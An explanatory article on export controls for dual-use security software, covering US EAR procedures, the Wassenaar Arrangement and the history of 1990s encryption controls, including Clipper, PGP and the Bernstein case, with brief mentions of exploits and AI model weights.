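# Controlling dual-use security software: encryption, intrusion tools, software exploits and frontier AI models

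## What is controlled and how export rules work

Dual-use security software protects computers and networks but can also be used to attack them or spy on their users. In trade law, "dual-use" usually means having both civilian and military uses, but for security software the distinction between defence and offence often matters more. Since the early 1990s, governments have tried to control who may have such software, mostly through export controls, which require a government licence before anyone sends listed goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign persons. Governments began with encryption, then moved on to tools for breaking into phones and computers, and later to the secret software flaws that brokers sell. Since 2025, they have also been concerned about AI models that can find and exploit flaws.

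All of these cases present the same difficulty. Defenders often test a network with the same code that intruders use to enter it. Private firms and individuals write and own this code, and most of them have lawful customers. It costs almost nothing to copy or send.

Export controls are harder to enforce on software than on physical goods, and even physical goods got past Cold War controls. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry recount how Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with restricted machine-tool equipment in the early 1980s, which helped to make Soviet submarines quieter. Norway's trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's registered them as older models outside the controls. A program can be sent over the internet without false papers. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a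 peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that export authorities can hardly see such transfers, so enforcement depends on investigation, including audits that use digital forensics.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. For example, a program that public libraries use to show borrowers their accounts online might put each borrower's account number in the web address of the account page. The vulnerability is that the program checks whether a visitor has logged in, but not whether the account belongs to that visitor. A borrower who changes the last digit of the address can then see a stranger's name and loans.

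An exploit is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. Here it might be a dozen lines of script that log in once, step through the account numbers and save every page. A flaw is called a zero-day while the program's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The term also refers to an exploit that relies on such a flaw.

Suppose the person who finds the flaw reports it and attaches the script. The maker's engineers run the script to confirm the problem, add the missing check, run the script again to see it fail, and send out a corrected version, called a patch. Each library then has to install the patch. A library that delays may be worse off than before, because anyone can now compare the two versions to see what changed.

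The engineers used the script to prove that their repair worked, but a thief could have used the same script, unchanged, to empty the database. Nobody could tell these uses apart by reading the code.

### One program through the US rules

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). For example, a firm in Ohio might build scripts like the one above into a commercial testing product and receive an order from a bank abroad. BIS sets out seven steps for such an exporter, and the firm has to do most of the work itself.

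The first step is to determine whether the regulations cover the program, though coverage alone does not mean it needs a licence. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the regulations' scope, covers everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made products that contain US components or depend on US technology. Foreign software that contains controlled US code is generally covered once that code exceeds 25 per cent of the software's value, or 10 per cent for a few of the most restricted destinations.

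Next the firm looks for its program on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 5D002, which covers encryption software, the 5 marks the category that includes information security and the D stands for software. Exporters may classify their products without help from BIS, but they are responsible for mistakes. A product that matches no entry is classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

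The entries are deliberately long and technical. BIS argues that precise parameters let exporters work out whether their items are controlled, while broad criteria would leave them dependent on officials' interpretations. That argument is good for machine tools, whose accuracy can be measured, but weaker for scripts, because an entry has to describe what the code does, and the library script does the same thing for everyone who runs it.

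If the program is on the list, the firm checks a chart of destination countries and reasons for control. An X in the box for that country and reason means the export needs a licence.

The buyer and the buyer's plans can also trigger a licence requirement, even for a product that is not on the list. The firm must check the bank against the government's screening lists. These include the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. BIS usually refuses these licences. A firm that knows its product will go into a nuclear or missile programme may also need a licence, even if it could otherwise export the product without one. Lawyers call such rules "catch-all" controls. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, a power that became prominent in June 2026.

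Even when an export requires a licence, a firm can skip the application if it qualifies for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for exports that meet set conditions. But exceptions generally do not override prohibitions on conduct, such as dealing with barred parties.

Otherwise, the firm applies to BIS for a license. BIS considers the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, and some cases require consultation with other governments. A firm can appeal a refusal.

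### Exports that never leave the country

Suppose the Ohio firm sells nothing abroad but hires a foreign programmer to work in its office. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This rule does not cover releasing object code, the machine-readable form that customers run.

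Letting someone see controlled source code on a screen counts as a release, and so does revealing it in conversation. According to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* page, permanent residents of the United States and certain protected persons are exempt, so the burden falls mainly on people with temporary status.

The firm may need a licence before a colleague at the next desk reads the code, yet it can sometimes store the same code on a server in another country without one. BIS does not treat such storage as an export if the code is unclassified, strong end-to-end encryption protects it throughout, and the firm does not deliberately keep it in certain restricted countries. Anyone who hands over a password or other means of access, knowing that this will release the code, needs the same permission as for handing over the code itself.

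### The exclusion for published material

Published material is almost entirely outside the export control system. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* removes unclassified software and technology from the EAR once the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further. Material counts as published if it is available on a public website, in an open library or at a conference that anyone interested can attend. Submitting a manuscript to a journal in the hope of publication also qualifies.

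So the Ohio firm might need a licence to sell its program to one foreign bank, but not to post it online where anyone, including criminals, could download it. This difference makes some sense, because requiring a licence for something already public would achieve little, and requiring permission to publish raises free-speech problems, as US officials found with encryption in the 1990s.

Published encryption software is excluded from the EAR only if it meets separate conditions. Certain files that anyone can feed straight into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a firearm or its frame also stay under the EAR, even when published. Regulators have therefore been willing to control published code when it lets someone with little skill do something dangerous. It is debatable whether exploits belong in that class, because some work at the press of a key while others fail outside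 the laboratory.

Other countries have similar exclusions. Global Affairs Canada exempts technology "in the public domain" and basic scientific research, and SIPRI describes such exemptions as general practice.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of the US list comes from lists that governments negotiate together. From 1949, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It was not based on a treaty, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present controls on China, describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement". CoCom ended in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with Russia among the founders. The Arrangement has 42 participating states, according to its *About Us* page. They agree by consensus on one list of arms and another of dual-use items, then apply the lists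 through their own laws. The Arrangement has a small secretariat in Vienna and no enforcement powers. Under its founding text (1996), each state decides for itself whether to allow a sale, even if another has refused it. A state that approves essentially the same deal that another has refused within the past three years only has to notify the others, within 60 days.

Decisions require consensus, so every member has a veto. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025, reports that Russia blocked several additions to the lists and that the EU and a growing number of states adopted them anyway. *The EU's strategic use of sanctions and export controls in 2026* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the European Commission got around these vetoes by treating the blocked items as commitments that member states had already accepted, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus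 one".

China and Israel are outside the Arrangement. Israel, a large exporter of intrusion tools, therefore has no vote on the Wassenaar lists, but BIS's *Israel Export Control Information* page confirms that it requires permission to export anything on them. According to Lawfare's *Can Export Controls Tame Cyber Technology?*, Israeli law adopts changes to the lists automatically, and the 2013 additions on intrusion software surprised Israel's own regulators. Russia is a member but uses its vote to keep items off the lists, so membership is a poor guide to the law that an exporter faces.

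### Four things a rule can attach to

An export rule can apply to an artefact, to knowledge, to a service, or to a named buyer or seller. The choice determines what officials must be able to describe or find.

Most list entries for software control artefacts, which are things that someone can copy and hand over, such as programs. An official can compare a program with the entry, at least in principle, and a seller can do so in advance. But as in the library example, any description that fits the thief's script also fits the engineers' copy. Licensing can also do little once copies are public.

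Controls on knowledge target the ability to make or use a controlled item. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which shaped US Defense Department policy, urged officials to worry less about finished goods and more about design and manufacturing know-how: "Technology is not science and it is not products." *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how the controls then grew and the line between civilian and military technology blurred, because the same know-how serves both. The Bucy Report even treated widespread commercial use of computers as grounds for control, on the theory that it prepared Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. Modern control lists are narrower, covering technology only where it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance or function. Even so, knowledge spreads through conversation, and security research consists largely of people in different countries explaining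 software flaws to each other.

A service is work that one party does for another, such as installing a system, training its operators or arranging a sale. The Toshiba case also involved services, since the suppliers were still updating and tuning software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. The EU regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) covers brokering and technical assistance as well as exports, and Israel's Defense Export Control Agency, in its *Message from Director*, lists know-how and services alongside equipment. US rules also restrict some activities of US persons. A government that controls a service can interrupt it after the software has left the country. This matters a good deal if the product needs constant updates, but it gives the government no leverage over a buyer who needs no further help.

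Rules against named buyers or sellers don't have to define dangerous code. On 25 November 2026, the Council of the EU announced trade restrictions on 15 Russian entities with ties to the country's military industry (*Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, 2026). It also removed one organisation from the list. The Brussels Times reported in *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026) that this organisation had stopped the conduct at issue and given "credible assurances" about future trade. The prospect of removal gives a listed firm a reason to change, but it is easier for the firm to trade under a name that is not on the list.

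AI models do not fit neatly into one of these categories. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who holds a copy can run the model, so weights resemble an artefact, although SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar definition of technical data could conceivably cover trained models too. In August 2026 the US regulations still contained an entry for certain weights, 4E091, although the Commerce Department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule that created it. Hosted access means using a model over the internet while its weights stay on the developer's servers, so the customer receives answers but no copy. This looks more like a service, and it fits awkwardly with a US definition of export based on sending an item abroad or releasing technology or source code.

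## Encryption treated as a weapon, 1991 to 1996

Encryption software scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone who has the key can read it. In 1991 US export law treated most of this software as a weapon, listing it under Category XIII(b) of the US Munitions List. Stanford's *Encryption Export Controls* gives that category's heading as "Auxiliary Military Equipment". Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a firm needed State Department permission to sell the software abroad. These regulations were much stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for dual-use goods.

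The classification dated from a time when encryption was a military matter. Until the 1970s, few people worked on it outside the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress paid for, describes how officials loosened the rules from 1983 on. By 1990 they had moved software that only checks passwords or detects tampering to the Commerce Department's list. They also let banks use encryption of any strength for money transfers. Software that kept information secret mostly stayed under the ITAR. The ITAR entry covered anything "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", with no minimum strength, so it applied to word processors that could encrypt a file as well as to army radios.

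The licensing rules depended on which department's list a product was on. The Commerce Department had to decide on a licence within 120 days and consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent product elsewhere, and its decisions could be challenged in court. The State Department had no deadline and could refuse a licence on the general ground that the sale was against the national interest. Courts could not review its licensing decisions.

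### What the NSA and the FBI feared to lose

In the early 1990s, a significant share of the traffic that the NSA intercepted was unencrypted. The agency worried that encryption would become common. The National Research Council explained that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat, but 20 million might be. Major powers already made their own ciphers, which US export rules could not affect. The NSA risked losing access to the communications of smaller governments, companies and individuals, who would use whatever encryption came with their software.

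The FBI worried about crime at home. Louis Freeh (1996), the bureau's director, argued in his Senate testimony, *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety*, that encryption would make a warrant worthless, because police could seize a computer or tap a line and still be unable to read anything. He said encryption had already hindered investigators. The Soviet handlers of Aldrich Ames, a spy inside the CIA, had told him to encrypt the files he passed to them, and a telephone scrambler had frustrated a court-ordered wiretap in a major drug case. Freeh did not say how many such cases there were, and his argument was mostly about what would happen once every phone and computer had encryption built in.

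Export controls did not address that fear directly, since Americans could legally buy and use any encryption inside the country. But the controls still helped the FBI. In a written statement to the Council's committee, the bureau suggested that they had probably slowed the spread of encryption and reduced its sales at home too.

### How case-by-case review worked

A firm with a new product usually went to the NSA before applying for a licence or ruling. Its engineers explained the design, NSA staff told them what would have to change, and the two sides negotiated. Then the firm either applied to the State Department for a munitions licence or asked it to rule that the product belonged on the Commerce Department's list. A favourable ruling was better for the firm, because the government then reviewed the product only once instead of approving sales under munitions licences.

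The NSA pointed out that it approved nearly all applications, usually within weeks. Vendors replied that they never submitted the products officials had already warned them about, and that the NSA started counting the time only after the long negotiation had ended. Both accounts can be true, so the approval rate is nearly useless as a measure of how strict the controls were.

Firms often could not find out why their licence applications had failed, because some of the reasons were classified. Unwritten practice favoured banks and the foreign offices of US companies, but one US company was still waiting after more than a year for a licence that its government contacts had called a rubber stamp. The State Department could also delay exports to which the NSA had agreed. When a US bank wanted encryption for a branch in China, the department delayed the export because of China's human rights record,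 and a Swiss firm won the contract.

Officials also controlled some products that contained no encryption but had a "socket" where buyers could plug in their own. Nobody was sure what counted as exporting a program over the internet. In a March 1994 letter, the State Department appeared to accept posting encryption software on a US computer if the directory's name changed every few minutes and a public notice gave the current name and included a warning that the software was for US and Canadian use only.

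### Forty bits and two browsers

In 1992 the government reached an arrangement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that spared many firms this review. Mass-market programs could move to the Commerce Department's list almost automatically if they used the RC2 or RC4 algorithm with keys no longer than 40 bits and did not let users alter the encryption. To prove compliance, the vendor encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result.

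The National Research Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit on key length and thought it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders concluded that the NSA would allow a product to be exported only if the agency could easily break its encryption.

Netscape, whose Navigator was then the leading web browser, responded with two versions. The boxed version, for sale in the United States and Canada, could use 128-bit keys. Foreigners could download the internet version, so Netscape limited it to 40 bits. Downloading was much more convenient than going to a shop, so most Americans ended up with the weaker browser too, although no law required it. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could choose to replace themselves.

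Selling a single version with weaker encryption everywhere made sense for firms that made about half their sales abroad. Writing a second version cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions cost much more. As a result, the export rule also lowered the security of software sold domestically.

### What a longer key buys

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who has no cleverer method can try every key until the message turns into readable text, which cryptographers call a brute-force search. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, a search of every possible key takes:

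| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, about 72,000 trillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the right key halfway through. The last figure is nearly nine billion times the age of the universe, so a faster machine makes no practical difference. Using a 128-bit key adds almost no computing time for the user, so a weak key helped only people trying to break the encryption.

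Forty-bit encryption looked less weak in 1992, when nobody outside government had such a machine, but that soon changed. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, answered a public challenge to decrypt an order sent to Netscape's online shop under a fictitious name. Using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, he found the 40-bit key in eight days, after trying a little more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also broke 40-bit encryption in eight days, using a single graphics computer that cost $83,000. It tested some 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all.

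A year later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, linked about 250 workstations and broke a 40-bit challenge message in three and a half hours. In July 1998 the EFF's machine, which had cost less than $250,000, took 56 hours to find a 56-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in the 1970s.

Each of these searches decrypted only one message. In 1995 an amateur could not have decrypted Netscape customers' messages in bulk, and a thief had easier ways to get a credit card number. But the demonstrations showed that a 40-bit product could not protect anything valuable for long, using equipment that a university or mid-sized company already owned.

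### PGP and the printed book

Large vendors could bargain with the NSA because they had sales to lose, but Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, gave his software away. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which encrypted email with keys far too long to find by trying every possibility. It also let two people who had never met check each other's keys through acquaintances who vouched for them. Someone else posted the program to an internet discussion group, and copies soon spread abroad.

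Zimmermann had said that nobody should download or use PGP outside the United States. By 1993 he was nevertheless under criminal investigation for possibly breaking the arms-export laws. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges. By then PGP was one of the most widely used programs for secure email, so the investigation had not stopped its spread, though it may well have frightened other programmers.

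The same rules treated printed code differently from code on disk. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code of working encryption programs, and US copies came with a disk holding the same code. When the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting them, it allowed the book but not the disk. One cryptographer objected that terrorists could type in the printed code. Karn sued, and courts were soon considering whether source code was speech.

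The National Research Council presented the officials' reasoning fairly. Typing in code takes work and introduces errors, and officials trying to deny a capability to an adversary rely on many small obstacles, none sufficient alone. Releasing the disk would also have made it hard to refuse the next product. But the obstacle was low. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it. The Council concluded that the export regime, pushed to an extreme, "appears to be manifestly ridiculous".

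### The Clipper chip

While the PGP investigation went on, the government tried to offer the public strong encryption that police could still read. In 1992 AT&T had announced a device that would connect between a telephone and its handset and encrypt calls with DES. Matt Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would buy it. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a large number of the new devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. The White House announced the scheme in April 1993. It used a chip called Clipper and relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key.

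The manufacturer assigned each chip a serial number and its own permanent secret key, called the unit key. It then split the unit key into two parts, each useless without the other, and gave one to an office in the Commerce Department and the other to an office in the Treasury.

When two people with Clipper phones began a call, the phones agreed on a fresh key for that call, and the chips encrypted the conversation with an algorithm called Skipjack. The EFF's machine would have needed over 400,000 years to try every 80-bit Skipjack key. Before the conversation could start, each chip had to send a block of data called the law enforcement access field. This held the chip's serial number, a copy of the call's key encrypted with the unit key, and a short checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect errors or tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with another key that all Clipper chips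 shared.

Police with a wiretap order would record the call and decrypt the field with the shared key, which they held, to get the serial number. They would take that number and the court's authorisation to the two escrow offices, which each held one part of the unit key. With the two parts combined, they could decrypt the call's key and listen to both speakers.

Blaze worked at AT&T's own Bell Laboratories. In 1994 he obtained a related device, with the NSA's help and its permission to publish, and found that little stopped people from using Skipjack without giving the police a usable field. A receiving chip could not check the serial number or the locked key, because it did not have the other chip's unit key. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values, so a modified device could find by trial and error a field that passed the check but was useless to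 the police. NIST (1994), the government's standards institute, replied that the scheme still met its basic design aim and that most Americans' calls had hardly any protection. The second point was true, and it was the best practical argument for Clipper.

Blaze doubts that his discovery decided Clipper's fate. Customers had objections that better engineering would not have removed. The algorithm was secret, so they had to trust assurances from the NSA and a few cleared reviewers that it was sound. A database of everybody's keys would attract thieves and spies. Clipper also required a special chip, while ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing, and foreign governments were unlikely to buy a phone that the US government had said it could tap. Senator Patrick Leahy (1994) cited a Time/CNN poll in which 80 per cent of Americans opposed the scheme. The computing society ACM (1994)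 records that NIST still approved Clipper as a voluntary federal standard, ten months after the announcement.

By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its phone devices. Only two of the four models contained the Clipper chip, and most buyers of the Clipper-only model were US government customers. As a different inducement, the administration had offered in August 1995 to let firms export software with 64-bit keys as easily as 40-bit software if approved agents held copies of the keys.

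Many people also suspected that voluntary escrow would become compulsory. The administration denied any such plan, but EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, a privacy group's collection of official papers, includes documents in which the FBI argued for a domestic ban on encryption without escrow. At the Senate hearing in July 1996, Freeh told a senator that he would seek such a ban if escrow did not catch on, according to *Freeh Testimony 7/25/96* (1996), an account posted to a cryptography mailing list. After that, buyers had good reason to think that choosing Clipper would help to remove the option of encryption without escrow.

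### The case for delay

Officials in the 1990s expected export controls to delay the spread of strong encryption, not to stop it for ever. Senior intelligence officials accepted that the NSA would in time read less and less. The National Research Council identified delay as one of the controls' two main purposes, along with keeping watch on what industry was building. Each year of delay gave the NSA another year of readable traffic, which was useful even if the controls eventually failed.

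There were good reasons to think US controls could provide that time. American firms accounted for more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign firms built encryption into ordinary office software. Critics pointed to a survey by Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, which had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many of those products were poor. The Council's committee looked at brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found a British one that accepted a single-character key.

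Freeh argued for escrow in similar terms. He conceded that some criminals would always get unbreakable encryption, but said that most people use what is cheap and already installed, and that even criminals have to communicate with banks and other legitimate organisations. If escrowed products became the world standard, nearly everyone would use them. Critics often objected that strong encryption had already spread too far to control. Freeh replied that strong products existed overseas but were not yet part of the basic software people used. He also said that several allies had warned Washington against flooding the world with encryption their police could not break. Some independent experts supported the scheme too. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, called it technically sound and its safeguards extensive in her *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology,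 Environment, and Aviation* (1994).

The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption, but could not establish by how much. Most Americans did not use encryption even though they were free to, so low use abroad was weak evidence that the controls were working. This comparison is imperfect, because the same controls had weakened the products sold to Americans. Estimates of the market affected ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions. Blaze points out that the delay came at a bad time, because engineers were then laying the foundations of the web, and people have lived with the resulting insecurity ever since.

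The FBI's forecast about wiretaps did not come true in the first decade after the government gave up. According to Blaze, US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six, and it did not prevent them from getting the evidence in any of those cases. These figures leave out seized computers, which Freeh had also worried about, and investigators may not have tapped lines they knew they could not read. Blaze's explanation is that police had changed their methods. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the readable text or the key is usually on a computer somewhere, and investigators had learned to get it from there, sometimes without the owner's knowledge.

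## How the encryption controls were lifted, 1996 to 2000, and what remained of them

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The State Department kept only products designed or adapted for military use. Software firms had wanted this for years because Commerce's licensing rules were usually more lenient. But Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), denied encryption exporters most of the benefits. Clinton declared that exports could harm national security even if foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, and that officials could not argue the point in public or in court without exposing secrets. Commerce could still consider foreign availability, but it no longer had to. The order also let the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, review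 every application for an encryption export licence.

Earlier that year a federal judge had ruled that source code was speech. Clinton responded with a clause in his order stating that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it might also convey. *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit appeals court opinion, describes the resulting rules. The Commerce Department exempted other published software from control, but not encryption software. Putting an encryption program on a website that foreigners could reach generally counted as exporting it, but printing the same code in a book did not. Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that a computer could easily scan.

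### Fifty-six bits in return for a promise

Commerce's first encryption rule, in the Federal Register (1996), let firms export products with 56-bit keys for two years from January 1997 if they promised to build or sell products with key recovery. Key recovery was a broader version of the escrow scheme behind the Clipper chip. An approved agent held the keys, and that agent could sometimes be the exporter itself. Products with key recovery could use keys of any length.

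To qualify, a firm filed a business and marketing plan. Officials looked at how much research the firm would do on key recovery and how soon it would name an agent, then set milestones. Every six months they decided whether the firm had met them and could keep exporting. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the administration also hoped to change what Americans bought, since most firms would rather not make separate domestic and export versions of a product.

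In July 1998 the EFF's machine broke DES, which showed that firms were promising to redesign their products in exchange for permission to sell encryption that a small organisation could break. That September Vice President Gore announced that the government would drop the plans. *Encryption Items* (1998), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country after a technical review. It also allowed keys of any length for the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and for insurers, hospitals and online shops in a list of mostly friendly countries. Banks had received similar treatment a few months earlier.

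These exemptions drew some odd distinctions. A foreign shop could use strong American encryption to take orders, and an airline could use it to sell tickets, but the exemption did not cover general messaging or messages between customers. Hospitals qualified, but foreign drug manufacturers did not. Officials were trying to protect online trade but not conversation, although the same software could protect both.

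### Wassenaar tightens and loosens

The United States also wanted its competitors to face similar limits. In December 1998 the 33 states then in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to lift controls on all encryption with keys of up to 56 bits, and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But they removed an exemption that had let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. The Commerce Department called that exemption a "significant loophole" in a government news release, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (USIS, 1998).

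The bodies that oversee the internet's technical standards saw the same change as a setback, and deplored the new limits on software in the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998). The German government was pleased, according to *German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar* (1998), because members had relaxed the controls overall and had not adopted key recovery. For the US government, the lack of agreement on key recovery was the bigger problem, because American firms could hardly sell products that let officials read customers' files if foreign rivals did not have to offer the same access.

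### The January 2000 rule

The Bureau of Export Administration made the main cut to the controls on 14 January 2000, in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Firms could export encryption of any strength to any customer except a government, in all but seven countries, usually after a single technical review. Firms could start shipping if the bureau did not object within 30 days of receiving a complete request. They could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. The bureau decided what was retail partly from how many copies a firm sold, how it sold them and how much help customers needed, not counting calls to a help desk.

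Programmers who published source code without charging royalties for its commercial use no longer needed a review. They only had to email the bureau the web address, or send a copy, by the time they posted the code. The bureau also accepted that posting code for anyone to download did not by itself count as knowingly sending it to a forbidden country.

In October the bureau relaxed the controls further because the European Union was creating a free-trade zone for encryption. The bureau's *Encryption Policy Questions and Answers* (2000) explains that firms could ship most products to the EU's 15 members and eight other countries as soon as they had filed a request, even if the customer was a government. The change did not cover products specifically designed to break codes.

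Encryption stayed on the control list. Exporters still had to classify their products, submit many of them for review and report some sales afterwards. They needed licences for many sales to governments outside the favoured countries, and could not use the new exemptions to export to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria. They also had to send copies of their classification requests to Fort Meade, Maryland, the NSA's headquarters. These requirements let the government keep monitoring much of what industry was building.

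BIS later reduced the paperwork. Since 2021, for example, people who publish encryption source code have had to send a notice only if the code uses non-standard cryptography.

### Why the government gave way

The best-known evidence on foreign competition came from George Washington University in June 1999, three months before the White House announced the new policy. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, compared with 656 from 29 countries in a December 1997 survey. The university's own institute, CSPRI, says on its page *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* that the work "arguably" led to changes in the rules.

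The total is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers could identify only 167 products, about a fifth, that used ciphers clearly stronger than DES. They found most of the new entries through web searches, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the work. They judged foreign and American products comparable on average, but Commerce officials maintained in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)* (1999) that American encryption was better and that claims of serious losses were not "entirely accurate".

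However, the same officials conceded that hardly any customers tested a product's encryption before buying it, and that most went by price, features and advertised strength. An earlier study by Commerce and the NSA had found that customers sometimes chose a foreign product because the American one appeared weaker. A foreign product with badly made encryption could take a sale from an American firm and still leave its buyer's messages readable to the NSA. The survey was therefore better evidence of harm to American business than to American intelligence.

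The German firm Brokat is an example of how such losses could spread. German banks wanted stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat supplied it. According to a 1998 report by a presidential advisory committee, reprinted by Hoffman and colleagues, Brokat had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market within four years. It had used its advantage in encryption to sell banks other software, so encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The committee also found that key recovery had damaged the reputation of American products. Foreign governments and security firms often told customers that every American product contained a back door for US officials.

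American firms still dominated the world software market, and one rival's success does not prove that the whole industry was losing its position. Officials also seldom refused licences outright. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) records 1,749 applications in the 1999 financial year. Officials approved 1,517, covering exports worth about $3.7 billion, denied 20 and returned 212 without a decision. Like the NSA's earlier approval rates, these figures leave out firms that never applied or had already weakened their products.

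Congress pressured the administration but passed no law to lift the controls. None of the encryption export bills in the 1997–98 Congress reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that committees in both chambers approved bills in 1999, but the bills went no further. Vermeer's RAND study, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), credits legislation and free-speech cases with weakening the government's power to enforce the controls. The record supports a more limited claim, that officials had reason to fear that Congress would pass a law or that the courts would finally rule against them.

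Online commerce best explains the order in which the government lifted the controls. It exempted sales to banks first, then sales to insurers, hospitals and shops, and finally sales to almost every private customer. Each group needed to exchange confidential information with strangers over the internet, and each new exemption made the remaining limits harder to defend. Foreign competition made delay more damaging, particularly once the EU began to remove its internal barriers. The courts mainly influenced how the government treated published source code.

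### What the courts decided

Philip Karn, the engineer who could export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing its code, lost his case in a federal district court in Washington in 1996. The judge assumed, without deciding, that source code was speech, and upheld the export control because it was aimed at what the code did. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, an appeals court sent the case back without settling the constitutional question.

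Daniel Bernstein had more success in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the program, his academic paper about it or a set of instructions in English. It later said the paper did not need one. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in his favour three times, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her by two to one.

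The Ninth Circuit panel held that source code is protected expression when cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It found that the rules required people to get permission before publishing and gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse. Applications referred to the president had no deadline for a decision, and no court could review the result. Because the panel objected largely to how this licensing system worked, its reasoning left open whether a narrower system with firm deadlines and court review could survive.

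The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for operating computers. One judge in the majority saw merit in the dissent and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case, according to Internet Library, a site that summarises technology cases. The panel had also held that courts could not separate the controls on source code from those on other encryption products. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) shows that the government was therefore worried about losing both.

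On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). Even the EFF, which supported Bernstein, acknowledged this at the time. The rehearing never took place. The government issued the January 2000 rule, and in April the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel. Many later accounts stop at the panel's opinion and say that *Bernstein* established that code is speech, or that it ended the controls.

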